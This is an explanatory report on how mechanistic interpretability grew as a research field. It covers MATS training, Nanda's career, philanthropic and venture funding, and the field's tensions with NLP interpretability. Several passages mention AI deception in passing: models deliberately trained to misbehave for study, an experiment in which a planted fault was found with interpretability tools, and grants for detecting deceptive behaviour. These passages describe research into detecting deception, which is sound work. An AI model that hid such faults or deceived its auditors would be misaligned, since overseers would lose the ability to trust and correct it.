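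Nanda's career is the best-documented example of how far an early entrant could go. He has no PhD, and after leaving Anthropic he worked independently. In early 2023 he was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team, and by July 2025 he was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. He told 80,000 Hours that this was mostly luck, because he joined when the field was tiny but attracting a lot of excitement, and a newcomer to a fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people. Someone who joined in 2025 had a couple of hundred people ahead of them.

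Most newcomers had less dramatic results. Jay Bailey took Nanda's training in the winter of 2022–23 and did not get into the in-person programme, but said it helped him decide whether he wanted to stay in the field. Itamar Pres, a trainee the following summer, was still finding his way during the research sprint but finished it eager to do more. One person in the alumni survey said a workshop paper written at MATS led directly to a job in AI alignment. Another had applied for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that they would do much good. MATS chose which of these comments to publish, so they cannot show how common each outcome was.

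### Cheap experiments and quick results

In his guide, Nanda calls the field "unusually easy" to learn alone because teaching materials are plentiful, computing needs are modest and feedback loops are short. GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the Mary-and-John circuit, runs on an ordinary graphics card. Training a sparse autoencoder takes more computing power, but newcomers can use ones that others have trained and shared, such as those in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

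The other areas at MATS offer a rough test of these explanations, because scholars in all of them joined the same programme on the same terms. Agent foundations is even cheaper than interpretability, since a theorist needs no graphics card, yet it had 8 per cent of the scholars, so low cost was not enough to attract people. Oversight research has a direct safety purpose, and several large AI companies hire people to do it, but oversight and control together had 17 per cent. In the comments on the retrospective, Nanda wrote that oversight research generally needs a lot of computing power and access to the most advanced models. He told Wiblin that control, a newer area, also had fewer teaching materials and routes into the field. Interpretability was unusual in combining cheap experiments with good teaching and jobs at leading companies.

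This comparison involves few people, since 8 per cent of 63 is only five. MATS also chooses its mentors first and then selects scholars to suit them, so the shares partly reflect how many places it offered in each area. One commenter on the retrospective argued that MATS had shaped its scholars' interests through its choice of mentors. But Rocket and colleagues found strong interest in mechanistic interpretability among would-be scholars as well as mentors, which suggests that demand was high too.

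Nanda told Wiblin that the short feedback loops in mechanistic interpretability motivate him in a way that some other fields would not. His guide recommends making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything.

In the same guide, Nanda warns that some skills take much longer to learn, and that novices often become confident in a research direction before they can recognize a bad one. A student can find out within minutes whether changing an activation affected the output, but it may take years to learn whether the explanation was right, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

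### The pleasure of it, and the people who wrote about it

Nanda calls the field "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a problem that clever people find hard to leave alone. He finds the problems "very pretty", and his guide lists fun among his reasons for doing the work. One reader replied that they were too busy with their children to apply to MATS but would keep learning because it was "super fun and interesting". These anecdotes are reasonably good evidence that these people enjoyed the subject, but they do not show whether people who never tried other kinds of safety research would have found them as much fun.

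Clear writing by admired researchers probably also attracted newcomers, but there is better evidence that it influenced people already in the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for everyone else, and cite the rush of papers that followed its first promising results with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's papers were required reading for Nanda's trainees. One example of a newcomer is the reader with children, who began studying language models after coming across one of Nanda's videos.

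The timing also fits, because Nanda was already producing guides and software in early 2023, before much of the growth. But popularity also produces teaching materials, because it attracts people willing to write tutorials. Nanda's view that his field has better teaching materials than AI control is plausible, though he admits that he is praising his own work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also quote a 2024 remark by Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. This is one professor's impression, but it fits the argument that newcomers chose the field because it was easy to enter, since people at that stage usually have little money for computing and no supervisor.

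### Safety, with or without the risk of speeding up AI

Many newcomers care about AI risk, which Saphra and Wiegreffe name as a common motive for entering the field. At MATS in the winter of 2023–24, mentors rated how committed their scholars were to reducing AI risk, and the median score was 8 out of 10. A score of 5 meant the scholar might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient.

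This explains why people chose AI safety, but not why they chose interpretability, because the scores cover scholars in every area. The alumni survey quotes two people who connect the two. One wanted to learn how to split networks into parts, so that interpretability could get started properly and eventually support a theory of alignment. The other hoped to monitor a model's internal reasoning for signs of deception. Both reasons are versions of the safety argument for interpretability from the field's early years.

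Interpretability may also have appealed to people because both AI companies and their critics could support it. This is a reasonable guess, but the alumni MATS quotes do not give it as a reason. The critics also had some reservations. In a comment on the MATS retrospective, one reader worried that scholars wanted to work at the big AI companies for prestige and career advancement.

Even less evidence supports the idea that people chose the field because it carried little risk of speeding up AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the alignment community argued against publishing any interpretability research because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities. Only one respondent to the alumni survey (1.4 per cent) reported working on AI capabilities, which is reassuring about where people ended up but doesn't show why they chose interpretability.

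### Job prospects

When MATS asked scholars which organisations they would like to see at its careers fair that winter, the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, though only 23 people answered. Kidd attributed this to most scholars working in areas where the leading teams were at these companies. A commenter replied that some people probably also chose their research because they wanted to work at the companies that did it, but the survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

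Mentors' ratings of scholars may be further evidence of career motives. Of the scholars rated 5 or less for commitment to reducing AI risk, 63 per cent had a mentor at one of the large AI companies, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Company mentors may have attracted more people who mainly wanted a good job, or they may have given lower marks. Kidd thought that both were probably true.

Starting research in the field was easier than getting hired, so any newcomers who came for a secure job were likely to be disappointed. At the end of the winter programme, more than 60 per cent of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, and more of them worried about funding than at the start. Nanda warns in his guide that his curriculum may be enough for an academic lab, but that most companies expect much stronger engineering skills.

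Short-term pay does not look like the main attraction. Alumni of earlier programmes said they would have taken part for an average of $13.50 an hour, and about a third said they would have done it for nothing. This evidence is limited because the alumni already knew how the programme had turned out for them, and anyone who found the pay too low had never joined. They may also have been willing to accept low pay because they hoped for a well-paid job later.

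### Mentors now send some newcomers elsewhere

By 2025 Nanda, the field's best-known recruiter, was advising some people to consider other areas of AI safety. He told Wiblin that he wanted more talented people in every area, but expected interpretability to attract more than its share. He said that someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area, such as control or "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

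One more newcomer counted for much less by the funders' test of neglectedness than in 2021, when Wiblin's rough figure for the field was ten people. Nanda accepts this reasoning up to a point, but he thinks people in AI safety rely on it too much because it treats researchers as interchangeable. He believes he would be much less effective in another field.

He gives similar advice about choosing a topic within interpretability. He writes in his guide that newcomers often pick up older lines of work without realizing that experienced researchers have moved on, and that small improvements to sparse autoencoders are no longer a good choice. The choice of topic matters less for a first practice project, which is only meant for learning.

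The guide also tells newcomers to publish something, because public research is the best evidence of what they can do and counts even without a PhD. Kidd discussed MATS admissions on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in early 2026, and the introduction to the episode, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, says that applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get in. Newcomers therefore have to finish a first project before they get a mentor who could have helped them with it. AI tools may make this easier. Nanda's scholars improved strikingly within six months, and he attributed a good part of the change to better language models.

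MATS has tried to move its intake away from interpretability. After the winter of 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues announced that they would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and make more room for evaluations, oversight and control. The mentor list for the following summer in the MATS slides still has 13 entries for interpretability, compared with eight each for evaluations and for oversight and control. By the winter of 2025, MATS was reporting that it had deliberately cut the share of interpretability in a cohort of about 80.

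MATS could halve the share of its scholars who work on interpretability and still train more interpretability researchers each year than before. In the winter of 2023–24, 44 per cent of its 63 scholars, or about 28 people, worked on interpretability. The same 28 would make up only 23 per cent of a cohort of 120, the size suggested by the number of offers for the summer of 2026. MATS also moved to three programmes a year in 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Because MATS made the cut itself, the smaller share is evidence of what its staff and advisers thought AI safety needed, not of a loss of interest among applicants.

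## Who paid for it, and how did the company teams grow?

AI companies paid for the first circuits research, mostly through salaries. Olah did the work as an employee of Google and then of OpenAI. When he, Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the company's direction, as Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The team's first results came from transformers with no more than two layers, which had no commercial value, so the founders were paying for research they expected to need later.

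Foundations usually publish their grants, but companies seldom publish what they spend on one research team, so the growth of these teams is harder to date. *Zoom In* had six authors, which gives a rough idea of the size of OpenAI's team in 2020. Wiblin's and Nanda's later estimates cover the whole field and don't break it down by company. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that several of the major AI companies had interpretability teams and that Anthropic was "doubling down", but he gave no headcounts.

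The scale of the projects is a better guide to how the teams grew. Between 2021 and 2024, Anthropic's team moved from studying tiny transformers to studying a commercial model, and Google DeepMind began training hundreds of autoencoders for others to use. Such projects need engineers and a large computing budget as well as researchers, but we can't calculate staff numbers from them.

### Olah's brief for the grant-makers

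Philanthropic money for universities followed. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on AI alignment. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful. Olah wrote the interpretability section, according to Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the request.

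Olah divided safety failures into known and unknown ones. If developers expect a failure, they can test for it and train the model to avoid it. He hoped reverse engineering would let auditors catch failures nobody had thought to test for.

His evidence came from the study of CLIP. Research on bias in AI tended to concentrate on race and gender, but his team had also found neurons related to pregnancy, mental health, religion and parental status. One neuron related to LGBT people made the model more likely to choose the words "I feel accepted". These findings are good evidence that looking inside a model can suggest new things to test, but weaker evidence of a fault, since a model can represent pregnancy without treating pregnant people unfairly.

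He asked for research on finding new features and circuits, extending the method to larger models, and dealing with polysemantic neurons. He gave an example of why the third mattered for audits. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what the connection means.

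The most ambitious goal was to reverse engineer one modern network completely. Olah thought InceptionV1 was by far the closest, with about 30 per cent of its neurons done. He argued that success "might make society much more willing to invest" in such work. Investors and governments took an interest before anyone had succeeded.

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply posted online, the writer agreed with almost all of this and favored understanding a tiny part of a network in great detail even more strongly. The writer had become much more optimistic about the field over the previous four years and gave Olah a lot of the credit.

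Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports awards totaling $14,459,002 in April 2022, a figure the funder later revised to $15,700,072. Open Philanthropy names 23 recipients, five of them under interpretability: David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. If all 23 had received equal shares of the revised total, interpretability would have received about $3.4 million. The real figure could be quite different, because the funder disclosed only the total.

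Olah was leading a team at Anthropic when he described what other researchers should get money to study. This gave him a lot of influence over the field's direction, though the grants did not pay for his own team. Open Philanthropy also gave a group led by Atticus Geiger $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, free course materials and a mentorship programme.

### Stricter conditions in 2025

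Open Philanthropy's next large call for technical safety research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), had a much bigger budget. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Seven of the call's 21 research areas came under "model transparency", which included monitoring activations, finding features and building benchmarks for interpretability.

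Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, but only one of the seven on transparency, which covered practical applications of "white-box" techniques. These techniques use access to a model's internals. Open Philanthropy explained that interpretability had so far had limited real-world applications, and that researchers had found few cases where it outperformed black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

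In his 2021 section, Olah had welcomed work that "generically makes progress towards mechanistically understanding neural networks". By 2025 applicants in the favoured area had to compare their technique with the strongest black-box alternative, a baseline the original circuits researchers had seen no need for. For example, someone who proposed to steer a model by changing its features would have to show how well prompting or further training did the same job.

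Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also gave detailed advice on sparse autoencoders. It called them a significant breakthrough but listed their known problems. It was more likely to fund approaches that differed substantially from existing ones, because it wanted to "avoid an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". It still supported reverse engineering and asked for more small networks that researchers could explain completely, partly because it worried that the field was relying too heavily on Nanda's modular addition model and closely related models.

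Schmidt Sciences, a second philanthropic funder, had a narrower focus. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

### Amodei's race against 2027

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, the month Open Philanthropy's call closed. He argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Developers can't rule out deception, and they can find ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them. Opacity also costs them business, because mortgage lenders, for example, have to be able to explain their decisions.

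Two developments had made Amodei optimistic. Researchers at Anthropic could now trace some of the steps by which a model reached an answer. In one experiment, a team had deliberately given a model a fault and several other teams had found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which could be years before such a tool was ready to check them.

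Anthropic therefore set itself the closer target that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay does not define "most" or "reliably", which will make it hard to judge whether the company has succeeded. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many the tools find, but a high score would not prove that the tools detect most natural faults, because nobody knows how many of those remain undiscovered. Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, far more than Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

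He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He warned that Anthropic would try to use the work to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and said that competitors who disliked this should invest too. He also appealed to academics and, as Olah had done, to neuroscientists in particular.

Amodei wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making such tests compulsory, because the methods were too immature for anyone to say what the law should require. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China. He argued that if these controls gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems. This is the most speculative part of the essay,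 since it requires companies to slow down when they are ahead. Amodei had supported export controls for other reasons long before he wrote the essay.

### Goodfire and the venture capitalists

Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. One was Goodfire, where Cammarata later worked. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a 2025 round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, less than a year after Goodfire was founded.

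Less than a year later, on 5 February 2026, Goodfire (2026) announced another $150 million in funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put Goodfire's total funding at $209 million. The February round was more than nine times what Open Philanthropy had given to all four research directions after its 2021 request.

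Goodfire sells access to what it calls a "model design environment", a set of tools for examining a model, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two main uses. One is helping customers train and correct their own models. The other is extracting scientific knowledge from models that have learned something people don't know, which is close to Olah's 2019 idea of "microscopes". Goodfire's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre.

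The company cites a result of its own for each use. It says that using interpretability during training halved a language model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It also says it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente. These results are more practical than most in the field, but they come from an announcement to investors and customers. A buyer would want to know whether ordinary training aimed at hallucinations would have reduced them as much.

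The first use also revives the dispute in Nanda's discussion group about whether to use interpretability tools in training. Goodfire sees the practice as a better way to build models and is putting more effort into it. A customer may be satisfied with a model that makes fewer false statements, even if the training has made the tools less useful to an auditor.

The valuation reflects investors' view of Goodfire's prospects and does not show whether the method works. Investors could be right about the demand for understandable AI even if the present techniques fail. Goodfire itself says it has "only scratched the surface".

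### Washington and the press

In July 2025 the US government included interpretability in *America's AI Action Plan*, in a section that also covered AI control and robustness. The White House (2025) observed that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence or other areas where lives are at stake. It recommended a technology programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, with the National Science Foundation and the government's centre for AI standards. It also recommended prioritising all three subjects in the next national plan for AI research, and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

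The section set no budget, and Breaking Defense points out that the plan recommends actions rather than ordering them, so it is evidence of official interest but not of spending. Olah wanted to find out whether a model was too dangerous to use, whereas the White House wanted to understand models so that the armed forces could use them more fully. Both aims require much of the same research, which helps explain how the field gained supporters who had little interest in the risk of AI taking over the world.

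Six months later, in January 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The listing shows that the field had become well known outside AI safety, but it reflects the magazine's expectation that the field will have a large impact, not a test of its results.

### What companies get in return

Anthropic says it funds interpretability for safety reasons, and its history supports this, since it began paying for the work when there was little prospect of a product. It is harder to show that the work has made anyone safer. Amodei conceded that the scientific progress did not directly answer how to reduce the risks, and he presented the experiment with planted faults as a first step.

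There is less evidence that interpretability improves products. Goodfire's result on hallucinations may be an example, and Amodei's plan to sell explanations to regulated industries shows that he expects more. But Open Philanthropy, which had no product to sell, judged in 2025 that useful applications were still rare.

Interpretability work probably helps companies recruit. Anthropic was among the employers that MATS scholars most wanted to meet, and Amodei ends his essay's appeal to scientists by mentioning open jobs on his interpretability team. The work can also lead researchers to leave. Tom McGrath led a research team at Google DeepMind before he became Goodfire's chief scientist, and Goodfire says he left because he believed doing his life's work meant committing fully to the start-up.

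Amodei argues that if companies had to disclose how they test their models, outsiders could see which ones were behaving responsibly, and companies would compete to do better. Anthropic's reputation would presumably benefit from such a comparison because of its long-standing interpretability team. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration also brought the company attention. Neither the argument nor the attention is evidence that customers or regulators trust Anthropic more because of its interpretability research.

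### When the field stopped being neglected

The funders' own test gives a rough answer. By Wiblin's figure of ten people in 2021, one newcomer added 10 per cent to the workforce. By Nanda's of about 200 in 2025, a newcomer added 0.5 per cent. Because the test multiplies its three factors, importance and tractability together would have to be 20 times greater in 2025 for one more person to do as much good as in 2021:

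10 per cent ÷ 0.5 per cent = 20

Both headcounts are rough, so the factor could easily be 15 or 30. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs had made some problems easier to solve, but a 20-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with the funder's view that useful applications were still limited.

A grant-maker choosing between safety projects also has to compare interpretability with other safety work. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, so a couple of hundred interpretability researchers would be about a third of them, if the two estimates count the same people. By that comparison, interpretability was no longer neglected. Amodei said the same year that it needed many more people, but he was comparing it with the effort that goes into building more powerful models. That comparison is the right one for a company or government dividing up its whole AI budget.

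The change probably came between 2022 and 2024. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy was asking researchers to study circuits. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS decided to train a smaller share of its scholars in mechanistic interpretability, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy was steering applicants away from the most crowded topic in the field.

Philanthropic funders still offered money for interpretability, but increasingly for projects with a practical use or a specific target such as deception. Some company researchers were moving the same way. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Venture capitalists invested more as the field became crowded. They wanted a financial return, so the number of people already working on the subject was no reason for them to avoid it.

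## How did universities take it up, and how much of the growth is a change of label?

Computational linguists were studying the insides of language models years before Olah's team did. Their field is called NLP interpretability, after natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. When researchers from AI safety moved into the area, the linguists first complained, and then many of them started calling their own work mechanistic.

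The field's growth is hard to measure because the number of mechanistic interpretability papers rises when researchers adopt the new name for work they were already doing.

### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose own earlier papers are in NLP interpretability, date that field's first focused studies to 2016. Researchers mostly wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar and other linguistic structure. They struggled to find an audience until transformers took over NLP and people wanted to know why these models worked so well. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

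Olah's team came from computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. At the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics conference. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, so the study of circuits was new there. Linguists had borrowed saliency maps too, but they relied more on probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons, and they sometimes checked their findings by changing the model. When Anthropic's team moved from vision to language in 2021, many people in the field were already doing similar work.

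The newer group had little contact with the linguists while it worked mainly through forums and chat channels. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started their reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could learn the subject without hearing of BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that the newer group mistook the linguists' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

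### The charge of rediscovery

The argument became public in 2023, when the newer group began to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called one paper on controlling language models important but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Others said that specific results were not new.

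Activation patching is the clearest case. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace it to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding out whether a cause works through some intermediate step. Suppose x and x′ are two inputs, m(x) is a component's activation on x, and y is the model's answer. The component's indirect effect is

y(x, m(x′)) − y(x, m(x))

In a study of gender bias, x might be a sentence about a nurse and x′ the same sentence about a man. The first term is the model's answer when it reads the sentence about the nurse but one component has the activation it would have had for the man. Researchers do this calculation when they patch an activation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues and Vig's team both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda's guide credited it to a paper published two years later.

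Sparse autoencoders also had predecessors in language research, where papers on sparse encodings had been appearing since 2018, five years before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. One forum exchange shows how easily people missed related work. A reader told a researcher working on sparse coding about several earlier papers on sparse networks, and pointed out that most of the researcher's citations were to other safety teams. The researcher replied that he had searched the literature but knew almost none of these papers, which suggested "a big hole in my knowledge".

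Steering vectors resemble older work less closely. In 2013 the program word2vec made it popular to do arithmetic with words, by representing each word as a list of numbers:

vector("king") − vector("man") + vector("woman") ≈ vector("queen")

Researchers also compute a steering vector by subtraction, but they test it by its effect on the model's output. This avoids one problem with word vectors, some of whose interesting properties had no clear connection to how a model behaved.

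The newer group often failed to cite earlier work, which hurt feelings and also hindered research. By 2019, language researchers had proposed controls for probes that seemed to work even on random representations. Autoencoder researchers might have tested their own method on random networks sooner if they had known about this work.

The newer group does seem to have added something. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarize its defence as the claim that more detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Induction heads support this claim. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, whereas Anthropic's team explained how one head uses information that another has written. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond existing work and say that it excited NLP researchers. They also credit the newer group with an interest in how mechanisms develop during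 training, though linguists had studied that too. Overall, they consider the group's methods a continuation of the older field's work.

Both sides tried to repair the split. Belinkov publicly invited the newer group to submit to ACL venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023. At the panel, Nanda conceded that his community put more effort into general machine learning conferences than into specialist language ones. ACL's restrictions on posting papers online before review had also discouraged submissions, but the association has since dropped them.

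### Why academics adopted the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation is mostly practical. Professors want students and need grants. Students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars for it. Student societies at some elite universities discussed the subject over free pizza. Many established researchers also used the term to show that they were part of a conversation that was attracting a lot of attention.

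This account relies on two well-placed researchers' observations, not on a survey of people who changed their vocabulary. It is plausible, but many academics also had good reason to use the name. For example, a linguist who trained probes could honestly use the word in its broad technical sense. Andreas wrote in 2024 that he still did not fully understand the distinction, which seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

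In the large review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues bring the two traditions together under one name. They define mechanistic interpretability in a technical sense, as the study of the mechanisms that let a network handle a whole class of problems instead of a single input, and describe two ways to do it. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept, such as truth, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, usually with a probe. The definition therefore includes the older field's best-known method.

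The review also covers uses of interpretability and its place in policy and society. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Sharkey and colleagues thought the field still had a long way to go by that standard. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review for the funder Schmidt Sciences from the views of 29 authors. Nine of them listed university affiliations, whereas *Zoom In* came entirely from OpenAI.

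Conference programmes show the same mixing. Olah and Nanda, both from the original circuits community, took part in the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, at ICML in July 2024. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, lists Wiegreffe as an organiser of the second workshop, in 2025. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a regional meeting that first invited submissions in 2024, welcomed work on "all aspects of interpretability". The name has also returned to computer vision, the field where Olah started. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues ran a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at the field's main conference.

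### What the counts measure

Each of the available counts uses a different meaning of "mechanistic", and each can rise for reasons other than new research:

| Count | Result | Closest sense | What could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the Web of Science database that use the term | 3 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 | Broad cultural | Authors add the term to work they would have done anyway |
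| Submissions to the main workshop | 143 in 2024, 320 in 2025, 801 in 2026 | Broad technical at first, later broad cultural | Researchers submit work they would once have sent to another workshop |
| People at the 2025 workshop | Over 600 | Broad cultural | Researchers from neighbouring fields come because the name now covers their work |
| Authors of *Open Problems* | 29 in 2025 | Narrow technical or broad technical, depending on the author's work | The organisers invite people who have long studied the same questions under another name |

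The database count comes from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who also explain why it is unreliable. It omits papers that study circuits or probes without using the term "mechanistic interpretability", along with nearly everything on blogs and forums. A search for the term can also return papers on biology or medicine, where scientists have long explained things by their mechanisms. The numbers also don't quite agree, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report only 24 results from a Web of Science search in April 2025, fewer than the table's three-year total.

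The count is certainly too low as a measure of activity. In 2024 the new workshop alone received about six times as many submissions as the database had papers. But the trend is still useful, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the same database for "explainable artificial intelligence", the name for a much larger field. Those papers rose from 934 in 2022 to 1,963 in 2024, or by a factor of 2.1. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose by a factor of 7.7:

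7.7 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 3.7

By this measure, mechanistic interpretability grew nearly four times as much as the larger field. Relabelling could explain all the difference. If researchers wrote the same number of papers each year on how models work internally, and the share using the term rose from 2 to 15 per cent, the number of papers using it would rise by a factor of 7.5 with no additional research. The first year also had only three papers, so one or two more would have changed the result a great deal.

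The workshop figures are larger but harder to compare from year to year, because the description of the subject broadened. In 2024 Barez, Chan and colleagues, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, defined it as reverse engineering trained networks to understand their algorithms and internal structure. In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers wanted papers that used a network's internal states to understand it, and promised to take "an expansive view". For 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the subject as "the study of how neural networks function". That definition covers much research that Olah's team would have classed as something else in 2020.

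The practice probably changed less than the wording. One of the 2024 organisers had already written, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, that the workshop welcomed any progress towards a principled understanding of model internals, even if it was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also loosened its submission rules. In 2024, it refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In 2026, it invited papers accepted by the main conference and papers under review at NeurIPS (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Some of the 801 submissions may therefore also appear in the counts of other conferences, which would exaggerate growth even if nobody had relabeled their work.

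AI writing tools are another likely cause. Between 2024 and 2026, single-author papers rose from 9 to 24 per cent of submissions, or from about 13 papers to about 190. This increase accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's growth. These papers also tended to score higher than the rest when the organisers ran the submissions through an AI-text detector. The detector measures only style, so a high score does not show that an AI system did the research, and some people use AI to improve their English. But when papers take much less time to write, a field will produce more of them without needing more researchers. Submissions to other AI conferences were also growing quickly.

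BlackboxNLP (2025) reports that the workshop received 99 submissions that year. Even if all 99 had also gone to the newer workshop, more than 220 of its 320 submissions would have come from elsewhere. By this rough measure, linguists who moved from one workshop to the other cannot explain most of the newer workshop's size. Some of the growth may still be relabelling by people in computer vision or explainable AI, or by linguists who published mainly at the ACL's larger conferences.

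There was also real growth in the number of people. Most MATS scholars who chose interpretability had no earlier work in the field to rename. Nanda estimated that there were a couple of hundred researchers in mid-2025. This is an informed guess, but relabelling affects it less than the figures in the table because it is closer to the narrow cultural sense of the term. More than 600 people attended the workshop at the end of that year. The difference would make sense if the name attracted many people who worked on related subjects or were just curious.

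The published counts don't allow a more precise split between new research and new labels than this. A study could provide one by randomly sampling papers from each year since 2018 and sorting them by what the researchers did, without looking at what they called it. It would probably show that the research grew considerably and that use of the name grew faster.

### Peer review, benchmarks and shared equipment

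The organiser who announced the first ICML workshop called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44, including the third workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Selection by ICML is better evidence of academic standing than publication in Distill had been, because the people who chose the workshops were not a small circle around Olah.

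The workshops also put more of the field's work through outside review. In 2024 reviewers did not know who wrote the papers, so an unknown student's work had a better chance of being judged on its merits. But workshop review is lighter than review for a journal or a main conference, and these workshops do not formally publish the papers. Anthropic still releases many of its most influential results on its own website.

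The number of submissions then strained the review process. The 2026 organisers had room for roughly 200 posters at the venue and used virtual posters for other papers that met their standard. They rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstracts were incomprehensible or the references were badly fabricated. The detector flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the whole text in 17 per cent.

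The organisers compared apparently human and apparently AI-written reviews of 24 papers that the detector rated as heavily AI-generated. Recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI reviews. This is a small sample, and the detector may have made mistakes. The best papers still seem to have been accepted, since over 90 per cent of the organisers' spotlight papers had little or no flagged text. But acceptance at a workshop in 2026 may be weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it was in 2024.

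Academics also brought more of the shared tests that Olah's team had once resisted. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* includes CE-Bench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders that uses pairs of contrasting stories. Most earlier automatic tests used another language model to judge the features, so their results depended partly on that model. With CE-Bench, researchers have a common way to compare how interpretable different autoencoders are. They would need a separate causal test to find out whether the original model uses the features. Linguists had learned to ask for such tests in their debates about probes.

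University researchers also needed access to models too large to run on their own computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, hosts large open models so that people elsewhere can examine and change their activations. Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* identifies its director as David Bau of Northeastern University, who was among the academics funded by Open Philanthropy's first call. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *NEMI 2024 Schedule* lists a talk on NNsight, the software researchers use to write these experiments. With both, academics can test claims about a large open model without working for the company that trained it, though they still lack this access to the most advanced commercial models.

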